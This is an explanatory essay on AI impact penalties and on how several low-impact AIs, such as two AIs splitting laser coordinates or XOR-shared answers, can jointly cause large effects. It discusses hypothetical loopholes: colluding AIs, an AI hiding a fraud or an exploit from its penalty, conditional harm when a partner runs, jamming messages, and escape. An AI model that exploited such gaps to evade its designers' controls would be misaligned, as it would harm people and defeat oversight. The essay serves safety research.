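# Can several low-impact AIs together produce a high-impact result?

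## What an impact penalty is, and why it can stop useful work

An impact penalty is a term in the goal of an artificial intelligence (AI) that lowers the AI's score the more it changes the world. It is meant to make a powerful AI safe even when the rest of its goal is crude. A weak program told to filter one account's spam will sort messages, but a very powerful one could do it by shutting down the internet. An AI told to cure a woman's cancer could kill her along with the tumour. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) start from examples like these in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They note that the usual remedy is to write exceptions into the goal (kill nobody, imprison nobody), and that the list has to grow with the AI's power. An impact penalty replaces the list with a single requirement that the AI do the task and otherwise leave the world much as it would have been.

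*Low impact*, an Arbital encyclopedia article, explains the appeal of an impact penalty. Any list of forbidden effects depends on human values in all their detail, whereas "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an AI could learn. A side effect here is a change to the world that the task did not require.

Several AIs under such a penalty can together produce a large result that none of them would produce alone. In April 2015 Stuart Armstrong published a short post, *high impact from low impact*, in which two AIs each supply half of an answer and together bring about a large, wanted result. Several AIs could do great harm in the same way.

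### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's whole goal as

U = u − μR.

The AI maximises U. The term u measures how well the AI does the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ is the amount subtracted from U for each unit of change.

The task score u needs a ceiling that the AI can easily get close to. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a 2012 essay, Armstrong imagines an AI that earns credit for each paperclip up to a thousand and nothing beyond that. Without the ceiling, enough extra paperclips could outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage. The penalty R should have no ceiling, because once the AI reached it, further damage would add no penalty.

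Suppose u runs from 0 to 1, and doing nothing scores 0 on both u and R. The AI can then always get U = 0 by doing nothing. A plan with a penalty above 1 has a negative U however well it does the task, so the AI will not choose it. With μ = 10, that rules out every plan with R above 0.1.

*Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong's 2013 follow-up, compares the plans open to an AI that gets full utility (u = 1) from a single paperclip. Doing nothing gives u = 0 and an impact penalty of R = 0. Making one or two paperclips brings u close to 1 and leaves R close to 0. Turning the universe into a paperclip factory raises u slightly further, since the AI becomes a little more certain that a paperclip exists, but it makes R enormous. If R measures impact correctly, the AI does best by making only one or two paperclips.

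### The baseline

R measures impact by comparing the actual world with an imagined one, called the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the AI never turned on. In their setup, the signal that starts the AI travels down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI runs, and ¬X is the event that it does not. The AI compares what it expects of the world given X with what it expects given ¬X. The chance of X can be very close to 1 but not exactly 1, because ¬X has to be possible for the comparison to work. The designers also shut the AI in a closed room so that people can't see whether it is on, since that knowledge would itself change the world.

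A natural baseline for an impact penalty is the world in which the AI never ran, since an AI that never ran has done no damage. The obvious alternative is the state of the world when the AI starts. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) found that this starting-state baseline causes interference. The agent is penalized for changes that other people or natural processes cause, so it gains by preventing them. Comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing avoids this problem but introduces offsetting, where the agent has a reason to undo the effects of its own work. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The penalty continues as long as the vase stays off, because the world differs from the inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to put the vase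 back. In a more serious example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths where it was before.

A stepwise baseline avoids most of these problems by comparing the agent's action at each moment with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. It still works poorly for tasks that are dangerous to interrupt. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, cites the example of a driverless car entering a bend. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the car's actions are compared with a crash. The choice of baseline remains a compromise, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reviews the same options before adopting the stepwise one.

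The never-switched-on baseline has a problem that matters for groups of AIs. If the signal to switch on the AI failed, the designers would probably try again. The baseline world would then also contain a working AI, so the first AI would seem to have made no difference. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this in a footnote and leave it for additional methods to solve.

### One measure in full

Any act affects everything that comes later, down to the position of atoms. Directly comparing the probabilities of completely specified worlds also fails, because each world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is zero under one of the two conditions. Armstrong and Levinstein's first answer is coarse-graining, which treats worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen set of variables.

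Their examples of variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The real list would run to millions or billions. For a world w, write V_w for the values of all the variables in it. Worlds with the same values form one cell. The AI estimates the probability of each cell with and without itself, and the penalty is the largest gap:

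R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

In an example with two variables, the pressure in Dhaka (high or low) and the Shanghai index (up or down), each of the four combinations has probability 0.25 if the AI is off. R is 0.01 if the AI shifts one combination to 0.26 and another to 0.24, and 0.72 if it raises one to 0.97 and lowers the other three to 0.01 each.

The AI needs only its own estimates of the billion quantities, so nobody has to measure them. The list must leave out anything tied too closely to X itself, such as the AI's electricity use, though a whole county's electricity use may be acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the hope is that no seizure of power could leave every variable undisturbed.

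Using estimated probabilities also keeps unpredictable, chaotic effects from counting as large impacts. An AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election might change the winner, but it can't foresee this, so its estimated probabilities hardly change. The AI must estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. If it estimated the size of the difference directly, it would predict that any action changes the path of some hurricane somewhere, and every action would appear to have an enormous impact.

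This formula has limits that the general scheme does not. It measures a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1, so if u is between 0 and 1 and μ is below 1, the penalty can never outweigh a completed task. Also, with billions of variables, each cell is very improbable whether the AI runs or not. A change spread over many cells alters each cell's probability only slightly, so the formula mainly penalizes an AI that drives the world into one predictable state. Adding up the differences over all cells, as Armstrong did in 2012, would penalize the spread-out change too.

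A reader of the 2012 essay raised the more basic objection that an AI might deploy nanotechnology on a vast scale to cancel its own effects and keep every variable on its expected path. The penalty would then encourage the use of power it was supposed to prevent. Another reader replied that u has a ceiling, so if any such project reliably incurs a penalty of at least 1, the AI does better by doing nothing. That reasoning is correct, but it depends on the measure registering the project.

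Armstrong and Levinstein sketch other measures of impact: how much knowing X would change the expected value of many different goals, whether a later observer could detect that the AI had run, and whether the overall shape of the probabilities changes. Later proposals penalise changes in what the agent itself can do.

### How the penalty blocks wanted effects

None of these measures separates good changes from bad ones. *Reduced impact AI*, another of Armstrong's posts from 2013, describes a comet on course for Earth and a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it, but no one knows where to aim. Suppose the only variable measured is whether the comet strikes, and the chance of a strike is 0.99 without the AI and 0.01 with its coordinates. Then R = 0.98, and with μ = 10 the AI's score for giving the coordinates is 1 − 9.8 = −8.8. Staying silent scores 0, so the AI does that instead.

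This problem affects even small tasks. In a comment on the 2013 paperclip example, a reader observed that if people want the paperclip at all, learning that it exists will affect what they do next, including whether they build more AIs. Useful output therefore tends to have a large R. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that people could report and discuss the mere fact that the AI did something, and that this could alter economic policy or the later development of AI.

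One possible fix is to exempt the consequences of success from the penalty. Arbital considers this for an AI that has to paint all cars pink. The exemption would rightly allow people to notice their pink cars, but it would also allow paint made of self-replicating machines that go on to consume their surroundings. Telling the two apart seems to require judging which consequences are acceptable, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) similarly argues that a measure of deviation needs some notion of value if the agent is to perform well, and adds that a measure without one also discourages good side effects that nobody planned. Victoria Krakovna, who led the 2018 work on baselines, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure independent of human values probably cannot be useful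 in the way people want.

Armstrong and Levinstein are more hopeful. They argue that designers cannot list every bad effect in advance but usually know quite well which good effect they want, so they can allow that effect specifically.

### Three ways round, and what is wrong with them

The simplest remedy is to lower μ. The designers start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. Nobody knows how wide the safe range is. A million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to causing a disaster. For tasks that people are bound to notice, there may be no safe range. Naiff and Goel add that people may not recognise when they have left the safe range, since the AI may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

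A second way is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty. Call the message O. The designers arrange for a random source to produce a message if the AI stays off, so that O is possible, however unlikely, in both worlds. The penalty then compares the two worlds given the same O:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|.

If the random source had produced the comet coordinates by luck, the planet would have survived too. Saving it therefore adds nothing to R, while an AI that also escaped and seized resources would still be penalized. But nothing now restrains the content of O, and a message from a very capable AI can be dangerous in itself. Limiting the message to a pair of coordinates helps with the comet, but less with questions that need long answers. Splitting a long answer among several AIs may not solve this, because, as a reader of the 2013 post pointed out, they could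 collude and compose their short messages as parts of one long one. Armstrong wrote in 2015 that the special channel "feels like cheating".

The third way conditions on an announcement of success. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and a chatbot or random selector gives it if the AI stays off. The owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make that announcement, so the AI's world must resemble one in which ordinary advice happened to succeed. Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump" because it makes a lucky outcome likely. In one version, it picks the best of a thousand stocks, which a random choice would do once in a thousand tries. The scheme's safety depends on lucky success being reasonably common, because otherwise the comparison world is itself strange. The AI can therefore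 do no better than the best advice the chatbot or random selector might have given.

The paper's fourth method is to divide the task between AIs. This doesn't change μ or exempt any message from the penalty, but each AI has to act as if the other were switched off.

### Indifference

Deceiving a capable AI about its partner would be unreliable, since the AI might well find out. Armstrong's method changes the AI's goal without changing its beliefs. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a guard who holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would have reason to take control of the explosives or the guard, but an AI whose score did not depend on whether the explosion happened would not.

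The general construction goes as follows. Choose an event E that the AI cannot make more or less likely. In worlds where E happens, the AI receives its usual score u. In all other worlds it receives a constant C, whatever it does. The expected score of an action is

P(¬E)·C + P(E)·u,

where u is the score that the action can expect if E happens. The first part is the same for every action. The second is u multiplied by a fixed positive number. So the action that maximises the whole sum is the one that maximises u on the assumption that E is certain.

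Suppose E has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and C is 5. An action with u = 1 has an expected score of 4.999996, and an action with u = 0 has an expected score of 4.999995. The difference is tiny, but an AI that maximises expected score still chooses the first action. It does so while correctly believing that E has only a one-in-a-million chance.

The method still needs an event that the AI cannot influence and can never rule out. Armstrong again proposed using the noisy wire. Suppose it carries a 100-digit binary code that switches on a second AI. The code almost always passes unharmed, but very rarely the random motion of gas molecules replaces it with a random signal, a coincidence he called a thermodynamic miracle. The first AI gets the constant C in every world without such a miracle. In the remaining worlds, the chance that 100 random digits match the code is 2 to the power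 of −100, so the first AI plans as though the second will stay off.

The code then goes through as usual, and the first AI may see the second one start. The only worlds that can now affect the first AI's score are those where the gas erased the code and then, by accident, wrote the same code again. The AI adapts to that possibility and reverses its earlier plans. It could foresee the reversal but had no reason to plan differently, because its score is C anyway in nearly all the worlds where it reverses. Armstrong calls this arrangement a false thermodynamic miracle. The AI acts as if the accident had happened, although the people who sent the code know that it was never erased.

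### Small by which test?

For an AI that works alongside others, "low impact" can mean several things. For example, two agents might each control one key to a safe that opens only when both keys turn. The impact is 1 if the safe opens and 0 if it stays shut.

The stand-alone test measures an agent's impact as the difference it makes when the other agents are absent. One key can't open the safe, so each agent scores 0. The leave-one-out test measures the difference that removing an agent makes when all the others act. If either agent is removed, the safe stays shut, so each scores 1. The group test compares the world with all the agents to a world with none of them, and the score is again 1.

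If instead either key is enough to open the safe, each agent can open it alone and scores 1 on the stand-alone test. Each agent's leave-one-out score is 0, because the safe still opens when one agent is removed and the other acts.

| Lock | Stand-alone, each agent | Leave-one-out, each agent | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both keys | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs either key | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Arbital's "backup AGI" (an AGI is an AI with general abilities) belongs in the second row. Two AIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each works out that the same things would happen without it, so it counts its own impact as almost nothing, although the two together change a great deal. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing the problem.

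The formula for R applies one test or the other, depending on the assumption about the second AI. Y is the event that the second AI is running. If Y is almost certain whether or not the first AI runs, comparing X with ¬X is a leave-one-out test. Assuming ¬Y on both sides of the comparison makes it a stand-alone test, and indifference makes an AI act as if ¬Y were true.

Designers can use the first row of the table deliberately. They choose a result they want, divide the work so that no part achieves anything alone, and let each AI pass a stand-alone test. The same row is a loophole if nobody wants the result. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large joint impact through their separate decisions, and suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence or outputs of the others. They call this a patch, and in the safe example it solves only half the problem.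 Indifference reveals the impact of the two agents who could each open the safe alone, since their stand-alone score is 1, but not that of the pair who need both keys, because each of them still scores 0.

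## Two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid

An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if someone supplied the x- and y-coordinates needed to aim the laser. A single AI under an impact penalty could work out both coordinates but would not reveal them. As in the 2013 comet example, the penalty for saving the planet would outweigh the AI's reward for doing its task.

Armstrong's design splits the coordinates between two AIs, whom Armstrong and Levinstein call Alice and Bob. Alice must give the correct x-coordinate, and she is penalized for her effect on the world, measured on the assumption that Bob is off. What happens if Bob is running makes very little or no difference to her score. Bob must give the correct y-coordinate, and his penalty is measured on the assumption that Alice is off.

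If Bob is off, nobody supplies the y-coordinate, so the laser will almost certainly miss no matter what Alice does. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore changes very little, and it earns her the full reward for her task. Her score is fixed if Bob is on, so even being nearly certain that he is on gives her no reason to withhold it. Bob reasons the same way about y, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

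### Alice's goal

In the notation of the previous section, X is the event that Alice is running and Y the event that Bob is. Alice's score is

U = C if Y,
U = u − μR_¬Y if ¬Y.

Here u is 1 if she gives the correct x-coordinate and 0 if she gives a wrong one or none. C is a constant that she receives whatever she does. This is the indifference term. The penalty compares the world with Alice to the world without her, and Bob is off in both:

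R_¬Y = max over w of |P(V_w | X, ¬Y) − P(V_w | ¬X, ¬Y)|.

Her expected score for a plan is then

P(Y)·C + P(¬Y)·(u − μR_¬Y).

As long as she can't change the probability that Bob is running, only the expression in brackets affects her choice, no matter how small P(¬Y) is. The same is true in the general construction.

The comparison only makes sense if Alice sometimes runs while Bob is off. The two AIs therefore need separate start signals, each with its own chance of failing. If the same signal started both, there would be no world with X and ¬Y, and R_¬Y would be undefined.

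Nobody lies to Alice in this design. In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong shows that a change to an AI's scores can have exactly the same effect on its choices as a change to its beliefs. Take two actions, and let d_Y be the advantage of the first over the second if Bob is running, and d_¬Y its advantage if he is off. The AI chooses the first action when

P(Y)·d_Y + P(¬Y)·d_¬Y

is positive. Doubling every score in the worlds without Bob doubles the second term. Doubling the odds that Bob is off would do the same, apart from a scaling factor that affects both actions equally. Multiplying the scores in the worlds with Bob by zero removes the first term, and the AI then acts as if Bob were certainly off.

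### A scrambled message or an absent partner

In the April 2015 version, both AIs are running, and each acts as if noise will scramble the other's message. In the version with Alice and Bob, each AI acts as if the other had never started. This version comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, whose title page is dated 2015 and which Armstrong announced in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017).

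Both versions produce the same coordinates, but they leave different things out of Alice's penalty. If she assumes only that Bob's message is missing, Bob is still present in both of the worlds she compares. Suppose he has diverted some electricity from the local grid, and Alice would cause a blackout by diverting more. Her penalty then includes the blackout. If she assumes instead that Bob never started, he has diverted nothing, so she predicts no blackout and her penalty omits the one that would really happen. The earlier version is safer in this respect.

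The later version has an advantage in timing. The designers can start Bob, or fail to start him, before Alice does anything, so she can no longer affect whether he runs. But he sends his message later, perhaps while she is still working, so she might be able to interfere with it.

Alice could have a strong motive to influence whether Bob's message gets through. *Utility vs Probability* warns that the choice of the constant C matters as soon as the AI can influence the event. If C is 0 and Alice expects a score close to 1 if the message fails, she gains almost a full point by jamming it, and the asteroid hits Earth. If C is 5, she gains by making sure the message gets through, perhaps by drastic means. Setting C equal to her expected score if the message fails removes both motives, but the designers then need access to her probability estimates. The balance can still fail if she learns something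 new before the message is sent. The safest course is to make sure she cannot influence the event.

The later version also requires that Alice and Bob don't meet, because two robots that could see each other would have to explain away what they saw.

### The numbers

Suppose the aim is one cell in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. The laser fires once, and it deflects the asteroid only if it fires at the right cell. When a coordinate is missing, a random number takes its place. Whether the asteroid strikes Earth is the only variable in the penalty. The chance that the laser hits then depends on who is running:

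| | Alice off | Alice on | Difference Alice makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob off | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| Bob on | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |

Let μ be 10, as in the comet example. Alice's penalty is calculated as if Bob were off, so she scores 1 − 10 × 0.000999, or about 0.99, for giving the correct coordinate. Silence scores 0, so she gives the coordinate. If her penalty accounted for Bob, giving it would score 1 − 9.99 = −8.99 and she would stay silent. A single AI with both coordinates would score about −9 for giving them.

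If each AI independently fails to start with probability 0.001, both run with probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. The laser's overall chance of hitting is also about 0.998, because it is very unlikely to hit by luck when an AI is missing. The designers can make the AIs more reliable without changing Alice's choice.

Alice therefore has a low impact only under an assumption that is false 999 times in 1,000. When that assumption is false, her coordinate makes the difference between a likely collision and none. Her impact is 0.000999 by the stand-alone test and a thousand times higher by the leave-one-out test.

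The two stand-alone scores add up to about 0.002, far less than the 0.999999 by which the two AIs together raise the chance of a hit. The chance of a hit is the chance of a correct x multiplied by the chance of a correct y, and each AI makes its own factor a thousand times larger. The first increase takes the chance of a hit from negligible to small, and the second takes it from small to certain. Each AI's penalty covers only the first increase.

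The design works only if half an answer is nearly useless on its own. In a grid of N by N cells, Alice's impact with Bob off is 1/N − 1/N². With μ = 10, a 10 by 10 grid gives her an impact of 0.09 and a score of 0.1, which is barely better than silence. A 5 by 5 grid gives her an impact of 0.16 and a score of −0.6, so she says nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein allow Alice to be "nearly indifferent" to the worlds in which Bob is running. The numbers show how nearly. Suppose the designers, instead of giving her a constant in those worlds, multiply her ordinary score there by a small weight k. Giving the coordinate then beats silence only if

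0.001 × 0.99 − 0.999 × k × 8.99

is positive, which requires k to be below about one nine-thousandth. If each AI fails only once in a million times, k has to be below about one nine-millionth. The more reliable Bob is, the closer Alice's indifference has to come to perfect.

### Another route to the second coordinate

A reader of the 2015 post objected that Alice must give some probability to people getting the right y-coordinate without Bob, for example from an observatory. The laser could then hit the asteroid even with Bob off, so her x-coordinate would no longer be harmless by her own measure.

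The objection is correct. With μ = 10, Alice gives her coordinate as long as the chance of the right y arriving by some other route is below about 10 per cent. With μ = 100, the limit is about 0.9 per cent. A designer who raises μ for safety therefore also makes Alice withhold her coordinate at a smaller chance that an observatory will supply the right y.

The laser itself could be such a route. Once people have the right x, they need to search only one column of 1,000 cells. If the laser can fire k times before the asteroid arrives, its chance of hitting is k in 1,000, and Alice's impact with Bob off becomes 0.000999 × k. At μ = 10, she cooperates if the laser has up to 100 shots, but stays silent if it has 101. If Bob reasons the same way, the Earth is left undefended because the laser can fire more shots.

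A change to the 2015 version would deal with most of this. The designers could put the source of noise at the laser's y-input, and Alice would assume that any number arriving there gets scrambled, whether it came from Bob, an observatory or a person trying one cell after another.

The same reader asked why Alice needs to know about Bob, when the designers could just ask her for the x-coordinate. That might work with a weak AI, but a capable one would work out what the number was for and expect someone to supply the other coordinate. Under an ordinary penalty, with μ = 10, it would refuse if it thought the chance of this was above about 10 per cent. Another reader made this point sarcastically, congratulating Armstrong on outsmarting an AI. A third feared that an AI unable to trust what people told it might kill everyone, as the only way to be sure that nobody would trick it into having a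 large impact.

Alice can know all about Bob, the laser and the purpose of the scheme. The design doesn't rely on deception, so these replies are unfair.

### Why use two AIs?

A more probing objection applies even if indifference works. The reader asked why designers would divide the coordinates if they can make an AI act on a false assumption whatever the evidence, and argued that if they can't, dividing the coordinates won't fool the AI either.

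Armstrong replied that he wanted to get work out of an AI without having to define difficult concepts. Deflecting the asteroid without undue impact on the world is difficult to define. Reduced impact seems easier to define, and a false belief is much easier still. Combining reduced impact with a false belief gets the asteroid deflected without undue impact.

This explains why he combines an impact penalty with a false assumption, but a single AI could use both. Suppose the laser has a tiny chance of failing to fire, and the AI is indifferent to every world where the laser works. If the laser fails, giving both coordinates changes nothing, so the AI's penalty is close to 0. The AI gives them, and the laser, which does work, hits the asteroid.

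Using two AIs is presumably better because their penalties leave out less than a single AI's would. The single AI ignores everything that a working laser might do, whereas Alice assumes that the laser works and ignores only what depends on Bob. If a malformed x-coordinate could swing the laser towards a city, Alice's penalty would include the damage that the single AI's penalty leaves out. Dividing the task is also better than exempting the AI's message from the penalty, because an exemption leaves the content of the message unconstrained. Alice's message still counts towards her impact, but only for what it would do without Bob's.

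This advantage depends on how the designers divide the task. A laser's aim splits naturally into two halves, each useless without the other, but many questions don't split this way.

### Planning for a world that is about to end

Alice measures her impact in a world where Bob is off, and in that world the asteroid almost always hits. One reader pointed out that an AI using this measure might start a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, to buy more computing hardware. To keep its impact low, it would choose customers who would only have saved the money anyway and who wouldn't want it back before the collision. By the AI's measure nobody would lose anything, since the asteroid would arrive before the fraud collapsed. In reality the laser hits the asteroid, so the customers survive and lose their money when they ask for it back.

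The worked example makes the problem look worse than the comment does. Add a second variable to Alice's penalty, which records whether the fraud has ruined its victims. Suppose the fraud leaves no trace in the measured variables before the date of the collision and always causes ruin if Earth survives. With Bob off, the probabilities are these:

| Outcome | Alice off | Alice gives x honestly | Alice gives x and runs the fraud |
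|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid hits Earth | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Earth survives, no ruin | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Earth survives, ruin | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The largest gap between Alice's world and the world without her is 0.000999 if she is honest and 0.001 if she runs the fraud. With μ = 10, the fraud adds 0.00001 to her penalty, so she would gain more than she lost if the extra hardware made her x-coordinate more likely to be correct by even one part in ten thousand. But ruin is certain when both AIs are running, and they almost always are.

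The fraud adds so little to Alice's penalty because nearly all the worlds in which Earth survives are already due to her coordinate. Her penalty already counts the existence of those worlds, and it hardly depends on what they are like. Summing the gaps over all outcomes instead of taking the largest makes almost no difference here.

A less deadly asteroid would help. Armstrong's later post, *presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact*, describes an asteroid that may miss Earth anyway and an imperfect laser that cuts the odds of a collision about tenfold. He made the change to keep the whole effect within the limits of another impact measure, but it also lets Alice plan for a future. Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.1 without the correct aim and 0.01 with it. Earth survives in about 90 per cent of the worlds without Bob, so the fraud has an impact of about 0.9 and she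 loses 9 points at μ = 10.

But at that value of μ, the designers wouldn't need Bob. One AI giving both coordinates would lower the chance of a collision by 0.09 and score 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is better than giving no coordinates. Dividing the task becomes useful again at μ = 100. A single AI would then score −8 for the complete aim, while Alice would score about 0.99 for her half and lose about 90 points for the fraud. On these numbers, the design works well for a moderate threat but badly for a near-certain collision, the example Armstrong and Levinstein use to introduce it.

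In the comments on the later post, Armstrong suggested conditioning on an announcement of success, as in the stock market example. The penalty would compare only worlds in which someone announces, a week later, that the asteroid has missed. Earth survives in all of those worlds, so the penalty would count the ruined customers in full.

That removes the problem, but also much of the reason for having two AIs, since a single AI could give both coordinates under the same rule.

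### A mathematical oracle instead

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the choice of task in a comment on Armstrong's announcement of the paper. She argued that if people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe mathematical oracle, an AI that only answers mathematical questions. The designers would write down the equations for the asteroid's path and the laser's effect, then ask the oracle which pair of numbers would make the asteroid miss. The oracle would need no knowledge of Earth, and its answer would be the only impact to limit. People could check the answer by putting it back into the equations.

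Without such a model, the AI has to work out the physics for itself, and Kosoy warned that even "correct x coordinate" can then be dangerous. If the designers define "correct" in Alice's task score as the number that leads to the asteroid's deflection, Alice may find a number that deflects it in a way nobody intended. For instance, Alice might output a very long number that exploits a fault in the laser's control software and takes over other equipment.

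Another reader replied that the asteroid example was meant to illustrate how two AIs that don't coordinate can each keep their impact low, not to be a plan for planetary defence. This answers the suggestion of an oracle, because the method is meant for tasks that nobody can write down as equations. The warning remains unanswered, and it applies most to those same tasks.

Alice's penalty offers some protection against unintended mechanisms. If her number could deflect the asteroid through such a mechanism without Bob's help, it would have an enormous impact in the world she assumes, so she would reject it. The penalty would not apply to a mechanism that also needed Bob's number.

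### Are harmful effects still excluded?

Armstrong and Levinstein claim that when both AIs deliver their coordinates, all negative impacts "can still be precluded". Their examples of such impacts are an AI hiding something dangerous in its coordinate and an AI escaping and remaking the world.

The argument about escape is right in the ordinary case. If Alice broke out and seized the world's factories, the measured variables would change whether or not Bob was running. Her impact with Bob off would be close to 1, and at μ = 10 she would score about −9. This assumes, as any use of an impact penalty must, that R detects the seizure. It also assumes that the effects show before the asteroid arrives, since anything that only matters afterwards adds as little to her penalty as the fraud does.

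Alice also has no reason to conspire with Bob. He could deliver anything he offered her only in worlds where he is running, and her score is constant in those worlds. The same is true of anything she might offer him. By contrast, two AIs that shared an ordinary goal and each had half of a powerful tool would have good reason to combine the halves.

The answer's format leaves Alice little room to hide content, because one number out of 1,000 carries only about ten bits, too little for a computer program. If the designers let her send a long message, they would have to rely on the penalty for protection. The penalty would apply to a message that did harm alone, but not to one that did nothing by itself and became dangerous only when combined with Bob's, because such a message has no effect in the world Alice assumes.

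In a follow-up, *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong described what he called a critical flaw in his own design. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only what the robot does when Bob is off.

Alice has no incentive to cause the harm, though, because a plan that hurts people only when Bob is running scores the same as an otherwise identical plan that doesn't. *presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact* describes a similar failure as an absence of optimisation pressure, and adds that this could still be dangerous. Chance or a trivial advantage would decide between two plans with equal scores. If the harmful plan made her coordinate slightly more likely to be correct, she would choose it. Because Bob is almost always running, nearly everything she actually does happens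 in worlds that don't affect her score.

The 2015 version narrows the gap. If Alice assumes only that noise scrambles Bob's message, her penalty covers harm that his mere presence would trigger, but not harm that depends on the correct y-coordinate.

To close the gap completely, the designers would have to penalise Alice for her effects in worlds where Bob's message arrives. Her largest effect there is Earth's survival, which has an impact of 0.999, so the penalty would make her withhold the coordinate. The designers could penalise everything except the asteroid's deflection, but then they would have to define a deflection without undue impact, which Armstrong divided the task to avoid doing.

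## A yes-or-no answer divided between two AIs

A reader of Armstrong's April 2015 post found a way to divide the answer to a yes-or-no question between two AIs, by mixing the question with another one that doesn't matter. Unlike the laser's aim, such an answer looks impossible to divide, because it is a single bit and it seems that two AIs that each reveal less than a bit can't give a reliable answer together.

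Two AIs, Alice and Bob, can divide the answer to an important question, Q, by using an unimportant one, H. AIs must be able to answer H reliably, while people can't answer it and think yes and no equally likely. Yes is written as 1 and no as 0. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Alice outputs Q XOR H, and Bob outputs H. Each acts as if the other's output will be a coin flip. Anyone who has both outputs can take their XOR to get the answer to Q.

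| Q | H | Alice outputs Q XOR H | Bob outputs H | XOR of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Alice outputs the true answer to Q if H is no and the opposite answer if H is yes. Someone who sees only her output can't tell which it is.

H has to be unimportant because Bob reveals its answer. If H were the question of whether a certain bank was about to fail, Bob's output could by itself start a run on the bank. The AIs also have to be reliable, since the combined answer is wrong whenever exactly one of them gets H wrong. If each gets H wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the combined answer is wrong 9.5 per cent of the time.

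### Why neither output reveals the answer

Take an observer who can't answer H and gives it even odds whatever the answer to Q may be. Let q be the observer's probability that Q is yes, and let A be Alice's output. If Q is yes, A is 1 only when H is no, which has probability 1/2. If Q is no, A is 1 only when H is yes, which also has probability 1/2. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Q = 1 | A = 1) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2) = q.

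The calculation for A = 0 also gives q. Bob's output is H, which is independent of Q, so seeing it leaves the observer's probability at q too.

Suppose officials near a volcano will evacuate a town if the combined answer to "Will it erupt this month?" is yes, and the true answer is yes. A random bit replaces any missing output, so with no AI running they evacuate with probability 0.5. A single AI that gave the answer would raise this to 1, an impact of 0.5. With μ = 10, the penalty would be 5 and the AI would score 1 − 5 = −4, so it stays silent. Alice assumes that Bob's bit is a coin flip. Under that assumption, the combined bit is a coin flip whatever she outputs, so her impact is 0 and she scores 1. In fact Bob outputs H, and the officials evacuate the town.

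Alice's stand-alone impact was small in the asteroid case and is exactly zero here, so no value of μ would stop her from producing an output. Her leave-one-out impact is 0.5, the same as the impact of both AIs together.

The same method improves the asteroid design. The million cells of the grid are numbered from 0 to 999,999, and H is a question whose answer is equally likely to be any of those numbers. Alice subtracts the answer to H from the number of the correct cell, adding a million if the result is negative. Bob outputs the answer to H, and the laser adds the two numbers, subtracting a million if the sum is too large. Alice's number alone leaves the chance of a hit at one in a million. It also doesn't raise the chance on a small grid, where the plain division made her stay silent. Extra shots no longer make her number useful, because it doesn't confine the search to one column.

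In this version, however, Alice has to solve Q by herself, whereas in the original design each AI found one coordinate. Bob answers a question that nobody cares about, but people need both outputs to read the answer to Q.

### Secret sharing

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide data into n pieces so that any k of them are enough to reconstruct the data, while any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. Alice and Bob use the simplest case of this method, with n and k both equal to 2.

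Cutting a message into consecutive chunks doesn't achieve this. *Summary of Lecture on Secret Sharing* (Malkin, 2019) notes that a party who holds some of a secret's bits has fewer possibilities left to search. The x-coordinate is such a chunk, and knowing it reduces the possible cells from a million to a thousand.

To divide a message D of k bits among n AIs, the designers choose k unimportant questions for each of the first n − 1 AIs. Each of these AIs outputs its k answers as a string of bits, which serves as a mask. The last AI takes the XOR of D with all the masks and outputs the result. The XOR of all n outputs is D, because each mask appears twice and cancels.

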